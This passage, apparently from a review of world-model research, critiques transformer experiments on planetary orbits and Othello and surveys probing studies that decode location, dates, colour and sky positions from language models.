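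Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates "as if it constructs different laws for each sample". The table is good evidence that the predictions did not obey Newton's law, but poor evidence that the network switches between laws. The five galaxies are random draws from the same pool of test points, and the same fine-tuned network made all the predictions. If its predictions had followed any short law, even a wrong one, the search should have found roughly the same formula for each galaxy. More likely they followed no short law, and the search settled on a different formula by chance each time.

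### Could any network have found the force?

A planet's mass has practically no effect on its path, but the force on the planet is proportional to that mass. If Jupiter and a rock ten thousand times lighter followed the same orbit around the same star, the transformer would receive the same tokens for both, but the correct forces would differ by a factor of ten thousand.

The positions of a planet and its star over time are not enough to determine the strength of the force between them. The planet, of mass m, also pulls on the star, of mass M, so the acceleration of one relative to the other is G(M + m)/r². The planet's path can therefore reveal at most the sum of the two masses, but calculating the force requires their product. In the simulated systems, the planet's mass is at most 0.2 percent of the star's, so it barely affects their relative motion. The oracle could determine the force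 because it received both masses as part of the state. Its success shows that the labels and the formula search were good enough, but not that the transformer had enough information to recover the force.

The objection is weaker against the inductive bias probe. There the planet's mass is one of six numbers in a weighted sum, and it is never above 0.001, while the coordinates can be in the tens. Unless the researchers rescaled the six numbers first, the mass contributes almost nothing to the labels. One can work out the other five numbers from a long enough stretch of the path. The star's mass, for example, follows from Kepler's third law.

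Vafa and colleagues built a partial remedy into the experiment on the strength of the force. They fine-tuned on 9,000 of the systems in full and added two labelled points from each of the 1,000 test systems. Within one system only the distance changes, so a single label is enough in principle. If the force is F₁ at distance r₁, then at distance r it is

F = F₁ (r₁/r)².

If the force on a planet is 8 units at 1 AU, it must be 2 units at 2 AU, whatever the planet's mass. But the transformer does not receive the labels along with the positions. Labels affect it only by changing its weights during fine-tuning, so it would have to recognise each test system and have that system's constant stored in its weights. This may be possible, since fine-tuning ran for 10,000 steps on batches of 64, enough to go through each of the 10,000 systems about 64 times. But the experiment then tests memory as well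 as physics. The oracle did not have to memorise anything about each system, because it received the masses with every point.

The arrows for our own solar system escape the objection altogether. Before fine-tuning, Vafa and colleagues scaled the forces on each planet so that the largest had length 1. The largest force occurs at the smallest distance, r_min, so the length of any other arrow is

F/F_max = (r_min/r)²,

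and both masses have dropped out. The Earth's distance from the Sun varies so little that its arrows all have lengths between about 0.94 and 1. The Sun sits at the origin of the coordinates, so each arrow simply points from the planet back to the origin. For the Earth, then, one could get very close to the right answer with no physics at all, by drawing an arrow of length 1 towards the Sun. The transformer's failure on this task is the most damaging result in the paper. One can object that a few dozen labels are very little for a network with 109 million weights, which could fit them in countless ways. But the experiment was designed to find out which of those ways the network prefers.

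Vafa and colleagues also reran the whole procedure in a setting where the positions do contain the masses. They trained a new transformer on 10 million systems of two bodies, each with between a ten-thousandth and a hundredth of the Sun's mass, and recorded positions relative to the centre of mass. Now both bodies move visibly, and the lighter one moves more. If d₁ and d₂ are their distances from the centre of mass, a is half the long axis of their relative orbit and T is the period, then

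m₁/m₂ = d₂/d₁ and m₁ + m₂ = 4π²a³/(GT²),

which is enough to find both masses. They made the test easier as well, by fine-tuning on two labelled points from each sequence and testing on the rest of the same sequence. The match with the oracle was still poor. The symbolic regression gave

F ∝ m₁ e^(−r),

which at least falls with distance. But it omits one of the masses and falls far too fast. Between 10 and 20 AU, Newton's force drops to a quarter, and this one drops to less than a twenty-thousandth.

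The rerun is a slightly less clear test than it looks, because bodies this light orbit very slowly. Two of them 21 AU apart, in the middle of the simulated range, take about 960 years to complete an orbit. If half of the sequences still had weekly intervals, as in the main experiment, each of those would cover only one or two percent of such an orbit, and each body's path would bend by only a few bins. Inferring the masses from so slight a bend would be hard by any method. The sequences with six-month intervals cover much more of the orbit and are a fairer test.

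The objection about mass therefore undermines the original version of the strength experiment, but it does not explain the arrows and probably does not explain the probe's results.

### Lily pads and Othello boards

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to two other worlds, the frog's row of lily pads and the game of Othello, using five kinds of network. One was a transformer, and the other four read a sequence one token at a time and carry forward a running summary: a basic recurrent network, a refinement of it called an LSTM, and two more recent designs, Mamba and Mamba-2.

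With two or three pads, all the networks did fairly well. Scores fell as the number of pads rose to five, but the networks' top prediction was still a legal move every time. The transformer did worst throughout. At five pads it scored 0.48 for respecting state and 0.68 for distinguishing it, compared with 0.78 and 0.92 for the LSTM. A running summary suits this task because it can hold the current pad's number and go up or down by one with each call.

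In Othello, too, the networks nearly always predicted legal moves. The paper's table gives rates from 99.2 percent for the basic recurrent network to 99.9 percent for the transformer. The text gives a rate of about 90 percent, but the table is probably right. The 90 percent figure seems to be left over from an earlier version of the paper, which used less training data and listed rates of 89 to 91.5 percent in its table.

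Two lists of Othello moves that lead to the same board usually contain the same moves in a different order, so a network could score well on a test for the board by checking only which squares appear in the list. To rule this out, Vafa and colleagues used 210 openings made up of the same ten moves in different orders. They compared networks that had already learned to predict moves with networks of the same design that started from random weights. Each cell of the table gives the figure without this earlier training, then with it. The last column is for a separate task, learning whether black or white has more discs on the board.

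| Network | Respects state (R-IB) | Distinguishes state (D-IB) | Accuracy, which colour has more discs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 0.228, 0.632 | 0.990, 0.797 | 0.755, 0.792 |
| LSTM | 0.438, 0.563 | 0.681, 0.610 | 0.786, 0.901 |
| Transformer | 0.708, 0.703 | 0.843, 0.624 | 0.754, 0.956 |
| Mamba | 0.303, 0.682 | 0.929, 0.728 | 0.816, 0.937 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.468, 0.653 | 0.896, 0.694 | 0.821, 0.970 |

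According to the probe's scores, training the transformer to predict moves did not make it respect the board any better and made it worse at telling boards apart.

Vafa and colleagues suggest that the networks may extrapolate from which moves are legal next rather than from the full board. Two different boards can allow exactly the same moves, and training a network to predict the next move does little to make it distinguish them. To check, they computed D-IB separately for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and pairs with different legal moves. The transformer scored 0.46 on pairs with the same legal moves and 0.63 on the rest, so it was more likely to confuse boards that allow the same moves. The other four networks showed the same pattern. The gap was in the same direction but smaller for the lily pads, where all the pads except the two at the ends allow the same moves.

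They also fine-tuned a network to output the whole board. Even when its board was wrong, the legal moves on that board often exactly matched those on the real one. They describe the network as recovering "enough of" the board to work out the next move.

This is compatible with the earlier work on Othello-GPT, in which probes read nearly the whole board from the activations and editing that representation changed the moves, because the two kinds of test measure different things. A network can represent the full board in its middle layers and still, when it has to learn a new task from 100 examples, rely on the information about legal moves closest to its output. Likewise, representing a planet's own mass would not help a network trained only to predict the planet's positions.

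### What the earlier training did help with

The last column of the Othello table supports the opposite conclusion. A transformer that started from random weights learned to tell which colour had more discs with an accuracy of 0.754, while one that had first learned to predict moves reached 0.956. The earlier training also raised accuracy from 0.855 to 0.965 on whether black has more discs in the top or the bottom half of the board, and from 0.967 to 0.996 on a task about black's discs along the edges. All three answers depend on the colours of the discs, which the list of moves does not contain. Learning to predict moves evidently taught the transformer something about the board that it could use for other tasks.

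The probe did not detect this improvement, so it is unclear whether its scores predict anything useful. Vafa and colleagues combine the two scores in a ratio, R-IB/(1 − D-IB), and networks with higher ratios tended to do worse on the three tasks. The correlations between ratio and accuracy, recalculated from the published scores of all ten networks, are −0.48, −0.65 and −0.96. Vafa and colleagues print these correlations without their signs and conclude that networks with a better inductive bias do better on new tasks. The recurrent network with random weights has an extreme ratio of about 23 and accounts for much of the negative correlation, but the correlations stay negative without it.

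The problem may be the ratio rather than the probe. The ratio becomes very large whenever D-IB is close to 1, which can happen when a network's predictions are erratic. R-IB alone correlates positively with accuracy on the three tasks, at roughly 0.5 to 0.8. Still, the published evidence that the probe predicts success on new tasks is much weaker than the paper suggests.

The published results on planets do not compare the transformer with a network that started from random weights. The transformer's force predictions matched Newton's law poorly, but they may still have been better than those of a network not trained on orbits, as happened with the Othello discs. The results therefore show that this transformer did not extrapolate by Newton's law, but not whether learning to predict orbits brought it closer to doing so.

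Vafa also told MIT that he and his colleagues were asking whether such networks have made the leap from predictions to world models "so far", not whether they can. Seven months after the paper appeared, Liu and colleagues reported that transformers trained differently did contain the gravitational force in their activations.

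## Was the failure in the network or in the way it was trained?

In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Liu and colleagues blame the training. They argue that the tokens obscured the geometry of space. With better inputs, they report, a transformer learns either Kepler's ellipses or Newton's force, depending on how many past positions it is given. Their case against the original set-up is good, but their evidence that their transformer learned Newton's law is weaker, mainly because they never tested it on the tasks that the original transformer failed.

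### Seven thousand unrelated bins

The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained represents each of the 7,000 bins along an axis with an embedding, a vector of 768 numbers. These numbers start out random, so the embeddings for 1.00 and 1.02 AU are initially no more alike than those for 1 and 40 AU. The network has to learn from the training data which bins are neighbours.

Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes to the embeddings of the trained network that Vafa and colleagues had released, and got an R² of about 0.86 for both x and y. This is far better than random, but the bins cover 100 AU evenly, so the typical error is still about 11 AU, which is more than the distance from the Sun to Saturn. A circular orbit decoded with these probes appears as four fuzzy clouds.

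The poor map probably made the force harder to learn, but it doesn't show that the network couldn't learn it. Liu and colleagues go too far in calling the map a "deal breaker" on the grounds that the force depends on distance and a network without a map can't work out distances. Their probes read only the embedding table at the network's input, and they acknowledge that the map might be stored there in a nonlinear form. The same transformer also forecasts positions almost perfectly, which it could hardly do if its later layers placed planets only to within 11 AU.

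To find out what produces a good map, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers on an easier problem, points along sine waves between −1 and 1. They varied the number of bins, V, from 64 to 1,024 and the number of training tokens, D, from 6,400 to about 100,000. The error of the map closely followed the formula

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 · V^1.33 / D^1.15.

Doubling the data divides the error by about 2.2, and doubling the number of bins multiplies it by about 2.5. With more bins, each one appears less often in the data, so the network has fewer chances to learn where it lies. With 100,000 tokens, the formula gives an error of about 0.009 for 1,024 bins and 0.0006 for 128. Embedding length hardly mattered beyond about eight numbers.

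The formula does not explain the original failure, though. For 7,000 bins and 20 billion tokens, it predicts an error of about one ten-millionth, but the actual error was 0.14. Liu and colleagues saw the formula begin to break down with 7,000 bins, when improvement slowed markedly as they raised the data towards 100 million tokens. Cutting the number of bins to 128 helped a lot, but in the original simulation each bin would then be 0.78 AU wide, and the Earth's whole orbit would fit into four bins along each axis.

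### What a bin hides

Some simple arithmetic reveals another problem with the bins. Each is 100/7,000 = 0.0143 AU wide. Without gravity, a planet would carry on in a straight line, and its next position would be 2r_t − r_{t−1}, where r_t is its present position and r_{t−1} the one before. Gravity shifts it from there by about

|r_{t+1} − 2r_t + r_{t−1}| ≈ GM Δt² / r²,

where Δt is the time between positions. For the Earth and an interval of one week, this comes to 0.0145 AU, or one bin. Jupiter is 5.2 times as far from the Sun, so its acceleration is 27 times smaller and the shift is only 0.04 of a bin. For Neptune it is about a thousandth of a bin. Rounding the three positions to their bins typically adds an error of 0.7 of a bin. Three successive weekly positions therefore give a rough value for the Earth's acceleration and practically no information about Jupiter's.

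A network could still find Jupiter's acceleration by comparing positions further apart in time, since the shift that the acceleration causes grows with the square of the interval. The shift reaches about one bin over five weeks, and the network would have to combine many such positions to measure it well. It would then be using a long stretch of the path, as one does when fitting an ellipse.

The sequences with six-month intervals have the opposite problem. Jupiter's path bends by about 25 bins from one position to the next, which is easy to detect. But the Earth travels halfway round the Sun in that time, too far to predict by computing the force at one point and taking a single step. The original data therefore favoured fitting whole orbits for many of the planets, whatever the type of network.

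### Continuous coordinates

Vafa and colleagues had tried the obvious remedy, which is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers instead of tokens and train it to minimise the squared distance between the predicted and true positions. They found that tokens worked better.

Liu and colleagues found a likely reason. To forecast many steps ahead, a network uses each prediction as the input for the next, so small errors build up. Tokens limit this buildup because every prediction has to be one of the bins. Without tokens, a network given 50 points of an orbit often predicted that the planet would fall into the star or fly off to infinity within the next 50.

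They solved this by adding random noise to the input positions during training while still training the network to predict the true next position. The network then learns to recover from slightly wrong inputs, such as its own earlier predictions. With the best amount of noise, these networks forecast better than the best token-based networks at every training set size. Without noise, they could do worse than the token-based networks when data were plentiful, as in the original experiment.

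The comparison used a much simpler world than the original. A single planet orbits a star at the origin, and GM is always 1. Half the long axis of the orbit is between 0.5 and 2 units. Each sequence has 100 positions, spaced 0.2 time units apart, so a planet on a circular orbit at distance 1 takes about 31 steps per orbit, and every sequence covers at least one full orbit.

### Two positions or a hundred

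Liu and colleagues obtained a precise representation of the force only after they shortened the context, the series of past positions given to the network. Continuous coordinates and noise had not been enough. Two positions close together in time give a planet's position and velocity, and Newton's mechanics requires no other information about its past. They therefore trained a transformer on a context of only the last two positions and compared it with one that had a context of 100.

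They fitted linear probes to activations throughout each network and kept the best result for each quantity. The Newtonian quantities were the strength of the force and its two components. The Keplerian quantities were half the ellipse's long axis, half its short axis, and the Laplace–Runge–Lenz vector, which points towards the planet's closest point to the star and is longer for more elongated orbits.

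| Positions the network can see | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Networks with contexts in between gave results in between. (One caption in the paper's appendix has the two ends the wrong way round.)

The network with 100 positions also made better long-range forecasts. Liu and colleagues explain that an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise than a step computed from two. The difference is unsurprising if they kept the noise on each coordinate at 0.1, the level that worked best in their earlier tests, because gravity shifts a planet at distance 1 by only 0.04 units in one step.

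This makes it hard to present the short context as a way of discovering laws. A researcher who didn't know Newton's law and chose the context length by forecast accuracy would use 100 positions. Liu and colleagues chose two because they knew that the law is a second-order differential equation, which gives the acceleration. They are right that this is a much weaker hint than building in the law itself, but it still depends on knowing the form of the law in advance.

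The short context also works only because GM is always 1, so the network can store that constant in its weights during training, and the acceleration depends only on where the planet is. Two positions are enough to work out a planet's velocity but not the mass of its star. In the original simulation the stars had different masses, so two planets could pass through the same two points around different stars and then follow different paths. A network would need at least a third position to tell them apart, so the network that comes closest to Newton in this experiment could not have solved the original problem.

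### Is the decoded force a by-product?

Dividing the earlier formula by Δt² gives the planet's acceleration:

a_t ≈ (r_{t+1} − 2r_t + r_{t−1}) / Δt².

Each component of the acceleration is thus nearly a linear combination of the network's two inputs and its output. Any network that forecasts well encodes its output linearly in its last layer. If that layer also retains the two inputs, a linear probe can combine all three into the acceleration, even if the network never computed it. The "emergent" condition of Li and colleagues guards against a similar problem, a quantity that one can read directly off the network's output.

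The objection is serious, but it can't account for the whole result. The approximation is good only if the planet turns through a small angle in one step. On a circular orbit at distance 1, it is off by 0.3 percent. But some simulated orbits pass within about 0.1 of the star, where the planet swings more than halfway round in one step and the linear combination is far from the true acceleration. The force there is about a hundred times as strong as at distance 1, so these passages strongly affect R². The probes also recovered the strength of the force, which is not a linear combination of positions.

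The short network does seem to represent something closer to force, and not only because the force can be computed from its inputs. The longer network also receives the planet's present position, which is enough to compute the force when GM is fixed, yet probes for the force reached only about 0.9 on it. Two positions determine the whole ellipse once GM is known, so the short network could have computed ellipses, but the probes for the ellipse did worse on it.

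It is less clear whether the network uses that representation. If a network computes the next position from the force, the force should become readable in an earlier layer than the next position. The paper's appendix plots layer-by-layer probe results for the force, its direction, the distance, powers such as 1/r² and 1/r³, and many ellipse quantities. It doesn't include the next position, so the plots don't show which becomes readable first. Liu and colleagues also didn't change the activations to see whether the forecast changed as it should.

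The largest gap is that Liu and colleagues did not rerun the inductive bias probe or fine-tune their networks to predict forces. Vafa and colleagues had tested how the original transformer extrapolated after fine-tuning, but never probed its activations for force. Liu and colleagues describe that result as a failure of gravitational forces to emerge in the transformer's internal representations, though they probed only its embeddings. The original transformer might therefore contain the force in a later layer, and the short-context network might fail the inductive bias probe. Someone would need to run both tests on both networks to find out.

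### Testing for use on a spring

An earlier study with a simpler system did include the missing interventions. Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, trained 25 small transformers on the motion of a mass on a spring. The networks received positions x and velocities v from 5,000 series, each with its own frequency ω and interval Δt. Without friction, the exact rule for the next position is

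x_{n+1} = x_n cos(ωΔt) + (v_n/ω) sin(ωΔt),

with a similar rule for velocity. The four coefficients in the two rules form a matrix called the matrix exponential. They are not part of the input, so a network that uses this method has to infer them from the earlier points of the series. Kantamneni and colleagues also considered two textbook methods that approximate the motion and work well only over short intervals.

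Linear probes found the coefficients of all three methods, with an R² of up to 0.84 for the matrix exponential and about 0.66 for the other two. These results were consistent with the networks combining the three methods. Kantamneni and colleagues then replaced the activations in one layer with activations reconstructed from a single method's coefficients. The matrix exponential reconstruction worked best, by about a factor of ten. With it, 18 of the 25 networks still forecast better than guessing the average. When the researchers reconstructed the activations for a different time interval, the forecasts shifted towards those for the new interval.

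They also made artificial activations from the matrix exponential alone. The probes for the other two methods scored about as well on these as on the real activations, so the networks had probably not used those methods. Similarly, a probe might find the gravitational force in a network that computes something else from which the force is easy to derive.

The matrix exponential, the method with the strongest evidence, calculates the mass's motion across a whole interval at once instead of adding up the effect of a force over many small steps. This makes sense because some intervals in the data were as long as a full swing. As with the six-monthly positions of planets, the spacing of the data seems to have favoured one method over another. The evidence was much weaker when the researchers added friction. The best R² for the matrix exponential fell to 0.54, and the share of the activations'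 variance it explained fell from 0.78 to 0.16. The researchers caution that the finding may not generalise.

### Building Newton's other laws into the network

In *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022), Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues did recover the law of gravitation from orbits, using a network with much more physics in its design. They used 30 years of NASA data, at half-hour intervals, on 31 bodies, including the Sun, the planets and the larger moons. Their graph network has a node for each body and a link for each pair. A small neural network takes the displacement between two bodies and returns the pull of one on the other as a vector.

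The design makes the pulls between two bodies equal and opposite, as Newton's third law requires. It then adds up the pulls on each body and divides the total by a number that stands for the body's mass, as in his second law. Training adjusts these numbers and the small network until the results match the accelerations in the data. This network receives the accelerations as its targets and only has to learn how the pull depends on distance and mass, whereas a transformer trained on orbits has to discover that acceleration matters.

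Symbolic regression on the small network's outputs produced Newton's formula for gravity. The fitted masses were off by 9.1 percent on average, and by 1.6 percent after Lemos and colleagues replaced the small network with the formula and refitted them. The errors were largest for bodies that hardly pull on any others, such as Mercury and Venus, which have no moons. A body's mass can be inferred only from its effects on its neighbours, and the original simulation had left those effects out.

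Lemos and colleagues say that their result was possible only with these assumptions, and that no one can discover a theory without imposing some. Their search for a formula was also easier because it allowed only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, and excluded the sines and exponentials that appeared in the transformer's strange laws. The study shows that orbits contain enough information to recover the law, but not how much of the built-in physics one could remove before the recovery failed.

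### Replies and parallels

In a February 2026 blog post, *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, Liu takes a more relaxed view of the dispute, writing that world models are "not unique". He argues that people can predict a ball's path without integrating Newton's equations, and that a transformer that continues ellipses also has a world model, a Keplerian one. He applies this to the transformer of Vafa and colleagues, but the evidence comes from other networks, which had continuous inputs and a single kind of star. Neither the post nor the paper reports probing the original transformer for ellipses.

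Liu also thinks that strictly limiting context is the wrong long-term solution, since much of what a network must keep consistent, such as in a video, depends on the distant past. He would let some parts of a transformer use only recent inputs and others use all of them. His other proposal is to train on more varied tasks, because fitting ellipses works for a lone planet but fails for chaotic motion, while Newton's laws cover both. The second proposal seems more promising because computing the force would help the network forecast, so nobody would have to choose the context length with the answer in mind.

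Other researchers have drawn different lessons. *Foundation Models for Astrophysics* (2026), a review, contrasts the transformer with the graph network and concludes that "predictive equivalence is not mechanistic equivalence". It adds that building in physics too rigidly can suppress the effect a researcher hopes to find. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (2026) questions whether special constraints are necessary, citing interpretability studies in which causal structure seems to emerge without them. According to its subtitle, "invasive adaptation corrupts latent physics". If fine-tuning is invasive in this sense, the original tests may have damaged what they were meant to measure.

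Kepler's regularities have also appeared in a different kind of network. *JEPA-Anything* (2026) describes a predictive model trained on simulated positions and velocities without physical labels. In one run, the frequencies in its internal representation fell with orbit size *a* as *a*^−1.4991, very close to the exponent of −1.5 in Kepler's third law. This match does not test whether the model represents force.

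*Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) takes the most direct approach, training a network to output the force, energy and angular momentum of each body as well as predict the next token. Finding the force represented in this network would not be a discovery, since the network is trained to output it. But comparing the network with one trained only on tokens could show whether representing the force improves forecasts.

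## What do probes for place, time, colour and direction find in language models?

Language models learn from text, which rarely comes with true values like those a simulator records. Places, dates and colours are partial exceptions, because anyone can look up the latitude of Lagos, the year Cleopatra died or the colour code for violet and compare it with what a probe reads from a model's activations. But no law of motion links these values.

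The coordinates of Paris and Rome determine the distance between them, about 1,100 kilometres, and which is further north. If a model uses an internal map to answer questions about distance and direction, changing its representation of Paris's location should change its answers. Researchers have mostly tested whether a probe can read the coordinates, and less often whether the model uses them.

### Coordinates from a name

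Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, set out to extract a literal map of the world from a language model. They collected nearly 187,000 names in six datasets, three of places and three of people, works or events with a date. They ran each name through Llama-2, a family of open models with 7, 13 or 70 billion weights, and recorded the activations at the last token of the name. For each layer they then fitted a linear probe that minimises

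Σ(y − w·h)² + λ|w|²,

where y is the true latitude, longitude or date. The second term penalises large weights, a method called ridge regression. Some such penalty is necessary because each layer of the largest model has 8,192 activations, and an unrestrained probe could fit accidents in the data.

The table gives R² for names held out from fitting the probe, at a layer 60 percent of the way through the network. The last two columns give the proximity error for the largest model. For each name, this is the share of names whose predicted positions are closer to its true position than its own prediction is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the last column, the probe was fitted without examples from the same country, state, borough, century, decade or year as the name being tested, depending on the dataset.

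| Dataset | Names | R², 7 billion weights | R², 70 billion weights | Proximity error | Proximity error, whole block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Places in the US | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Historical figures, year of death | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
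| Songs, films and books, release date | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| News headlines, date | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The world map is good but coarse. An R² of 0.911 leaves a typical error of √(1 − 0.911), or about 30 percent of the standard deviation of the coordinates. For New York the typical error is 80 percent of the standard deviation, so the probe does only a little better than placing every school and bridge in the middle of the city. If the headlines are spread evenly over their range of 2010 to 2020, the probe's typical error in dating them is about a year and a half.

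The probes improved steadily through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Probes with a hidden layer did barely better than linear ones, reaching 0.926 for world places in the largest model. Pythia, an older family of models, did clearly worse. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens and Llama-2 on 2 trillion.

They also varied the prompt. Asking for the latitude and longitude made little difference to the probes' accuracy, so the model seems to retrieve a place's location whether or not the text asks for it. But putting ten random tokens before the name made the probes much less accurate. Writing the name in capitals also reduced their accuracy, though by less.

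### A map or a list of countries?

A probe can reach a high R² even if the model has no map. Suppose the activations had a separate direction for each country, such as "in France" or "in Japan", but no information about where the countries are. A probe could give each direction a weight equal to the country's latitude, and it would then place every French town at the centre of France. The probe would have learned where the countries are from the researcher's labels.

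Gurnee and Tegmark raised this objection themselves and tested it by leaving whole countries out of the probes' training data. A probe trained without any French towns cannot learn a weight for "in France". The error for world places more than doubled, from 0.071 to 0.164, but stayed far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing. In their plots, the probes usually placed a missing country in the right direction from the centre of the data, but not at the right distance.

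This is weak evidence for a map, as they acknowledge. The model could have directions for larger regions, such as western Europe, and a probe that had learned these from Belgium and Spain would put France in roughly the right part of the world. The evidence for dates looks stronger, because leaving out a whole century raised the error for historical figures only from 0.115 to 0.119, but the probe could interpolate if the model represents the eighteenth century as something between the seventeenth and the nineteenth.

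The probes carried over between kinds of place. When Gurnee and Tegmark left out one type of entity at a time, the error for world places in the largest model rose from 0.113 to 0.147, so the model probably represents the locations of different types of place in much the same way. The probes carried over less well for songs, films and books, where the error rose from 0.159 to 0.271.

### Colour words

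For colours, the ground truth comes from human perception. In the CIELAB colour space, the distance between two colours corresponds to how different they look. Its three axes represent lightness, green to red, and blue to yellow. *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021) compared this space with the activations of three early models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. These models learned from text alone, by filling in hidden words or spotting substituted ones instead of predicting the next token.

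They used a survey in which 51 people named each of 330 colour samples. As the true position of each of the 18 most common colour words, they took the average CIELAB position of the samples that people had given that name. They then ranked the pairs of words by how similar their activations were, and again by how similar their colours were in CIELAB. They measured the agreement between the two rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and averages 0 for unrelated ones.

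In sentences such as "the skirt is red", the best layer of BERT reached a τ of 0.24 and the best layer of ELECTRA 0.23. The highest score was 0.33, for RoBERTa given the colour words on their own. Ignoring ties, a τ of 0.24 means that the activations and CIELAB agree on which of two pairs of colours is more alike about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The agreement is modest but real, since it vanished when the researchers shuffled the colours. Fixed word vectors learned from neighbouring words also reached 0.23.

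Their other test gave much higher numbers, but these are less informative than they seem. It represented each colour sample as the average of the vectors for the words people used to name it, weighted by how many people used each word. A linear probe then predicted the sample's position in CIELAB. In the best layers of ELECTRA and BERT, the share of variance the probe explained was 0.76 to 0.78 higher than when the samples' positions were shuffled.

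However, 18 arbitrary vectors with hundreds of dimensions would probably have done well too. A linear function can almost always separate so few vectors, and so recover what share of people called a sample green and what share called it blue. Those shares alone locate the sample fairly well. The shuffling doesn't rule out this explanation, because it also destroys the link between the names and the colours. The same explanation may apply to word counts, which scored about 0.71 on the same test.

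Abdou and colleagues also found that models' representations of colour words matched human perception less well when the words often occur in fixed phrases, as "red" does in "Red Army". They only decoded the representations and did not change any activations to see how this affected the model.

### Directions in a rotated world

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested what a model could do with direction and colour words by prompting it instead of probing its activations. They used in-context learning, in which a model picks up a pattern from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. Each direction example was a small grid of zeros with a single 1, followed by a word for the 1's position, such as "northeast" for the top right corner. Each colour example paired a colour's name with its RGB code, the three numbers that specify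 a colour on a screen.

Such grids and codes are common on the web, so a model might remember them. Patel and Pavlick therefore rotated the worlds. After a 90-degree clockwise turn, a 1 on the right is "north" and a 1 on the left is "south". The relations between the words stay the same, but remembered answers are wrong. In a third version, they assigned the words to positions at random, which destroys the relations too.

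The experiments used four versions of GPT-2 and the largest GPT-3, which has 175 billion weights. The table gives the share of GPT-3's first answers that were correct. In the first row, the prompt showed all the directions and only the grid was new. In the other rows, the model had to name directions or colours that the prompt left out, such as south and west after examples of north and east.

| Task | Original world | Rotated worlds | Random world |
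|---|---|---|---|
| Compass directions, new grids | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Compass directions, new words | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.08 |
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom, new words | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.13 |
| Colours, new words | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

Guessing among the eight compass directions would score 0.13, and GPT-2 did about that well at every size. GPT-3 was wrong more often than right, even with generous scoring that accepted "red" for "deep tuscan red". Stricter scoring lowered the numbers but didn't change the pattern. But rotating the world barely lowered GPT-3's scores. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a look-up table could hardly produce this result for colours, because the rotated pairs of names and codes were new.

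A model might still need only a table of relations between words to answer correctly about directions. If it had learned only that south is the opposite of north, it could place south correctly in any rotated world once it had seen north. Such a table is much less plausible for 367 colours, but accuracy was also lowest there. The experiment shows that the model used relations between words to produce answers, which no probe of activations can show on its own, but it can't show what representation, if any, the model relied on.

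### The night sky

Outside researchers can probe only models with public weights, which usually lag behind the best commercial systems. The models they probe have still grown a good deal since GPT-Neo and Llama-2. In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) tested seven open models with 32 to 235 billion weights, including Qwen3, Llama-3.3 and Mistral Large 2. They looked for a map of 188 objects in the night sky: the 85 brightest stars, all 88 constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters.

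They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences, such as "the closest constellation to X is", and recorded the activations at the last token. They then kept only the top eight principal components, the directions along which the activations varied most. A linear probe fitted on all the other objects used these components to predict each object's position on a sphere. The probe has 27 adjustable numbers in total, compared with thousands for each coordinate in the Llama-2 probes, so it has very little capacity to memorise positions.

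In six of the seven models, the best layers gave an R² between 0.65 and 0.85 and a median error between 12 and 21 degrees. A constellation typically has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so the probe usually finds the right region of the sky but not a precise position. Leaving out one object at a time is also a fairly easy test, because a probe that has to place Betelgeuse has been trained on Orion, the constellation that contains it. Leaving out whole regions of the sky, as Gurnee and Tegmark did with countries, would have been a harder test.

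The layout is spherical rather than flat. A flat star chart plots right ascension, the sky's equivalent of longitude, so two neighbouring stars on either side of its zero line end up at opposite edges of the page. They would also be far apart in the activations if the activations followed such a chart. Berdnikov and Liokumovich compared the distances between objects in the activations with the distances that each layout predicts, and found that right ascension contributed nothing. They also found no consistent sign of the stars' distances from the Earth. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) reanalyses the activations and traces the layout to how often texts mention the objects together.

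The sky map depended heavily on the prompt. With prompts such as "the temperature of X is", it disappeared almost entirely from the top eight components and was weak even in the top 32. This is compatible with the finding that Llama-2's map of the Earth hardly depends on the question, because the Llama-2 probes could use every activation, including directions in which the names differ very little.

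This study, too, shows only that positions can be decoded, and one result casts doubt on whether the models need the map to know where things are. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich asked the models that can reason before answering for an object's coordinates, most answers for stars, galaxies and nebulae were within one degree. gpt-oss-120b was that accurate for over 70 percent of these objects, although it was the only model in which the probes had found hardly any map. The models must therefore have another way to retrieve coordinates, and Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open what the sphere is for.

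### Changing the representation

The best evidence that Llama-2 uses the information probes find comes from individual neurons. Gurnee and Tegmark searched for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe. In the 7-billion-parameter model, they found one whose activation correlated at 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. They then prompted the model with a work's title and creator, followed by "was written in 19", and fixed the neuron's activation at a range of values. This changed the decade the model predicted for a famous song, a famous film and a famous book. They repeated the test on nine other neurons from the same layer for comparison.

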